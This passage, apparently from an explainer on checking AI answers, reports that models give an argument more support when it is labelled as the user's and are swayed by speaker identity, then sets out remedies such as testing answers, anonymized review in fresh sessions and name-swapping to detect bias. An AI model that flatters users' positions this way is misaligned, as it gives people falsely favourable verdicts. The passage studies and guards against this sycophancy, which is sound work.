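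Presenting an answer as the user's has the opposite risk. It makes models more likely to correct plain errors, such as a wrong sum, but may also encourage them to agree with an opinion. In Christian and Mazor's disputes, both models gave an account more support when it was labeled as the user's side. Someone who asks "Is my argument convincing?" may therefore get a more favorable verdict than the argument deserves.

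Leaving out the author may reduce this risk. Song cites experiments by Choi and colleagues in which removing speaker labels from a debate greatly reduced the influence of identity on the models' answers. The Cross-Context Review prompt also presents the work without naming an author. No study has yet compared a user label with no label for both missed errors and false alarms, so this advice is sensible but untested.

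### Choosing a remedy

When an answer can be tested, testing it is better than getting another opinion. A programmer can run the code, and a reader can recalculate a doubtful figure or look up a quotation in its source. If no test is available, the user can ask for several solutions in separate conversations and look closely wherever they disagree. A fresh session or another strong model can then review the answer, but it should identify the faulty step so that someone can check it before changing the answer. Developers should also try the reviewer on answers they know are right, and record how often its valid criticisms lead to corrections.

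An open judgement, such as whether an essay is persuasive, has no single correct answer to check against. The user should paste the essay into a new conversation without saying who wrote it, and include the judging criteria and any requirements the essay had to meet. Asking for specific weaknesses is more useful than asking for a mark, because the user can check each criticism against the text. A second strong model may raise points the first missed. But if both approve, the user should treat this as little more than one favourable opinion, and a person should still make the final decision.

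To test for a suspected bias, changing the details of a case is more informative than changing the reviewer. Someone who suspects that applicants' names affect decisions can test this by swapping or removing the names on many applications, using a new conversation each time. If names should be irrelevant, the developer can remove them, along with pronouns and other clues, before the model makes any decision. If the suspected cause is something the user said earlier, a new conversation without that remark may be enough. If a different model disagrees with the decision, the user has a reason to investigate, but agreement does not show that the decision was unbiased.
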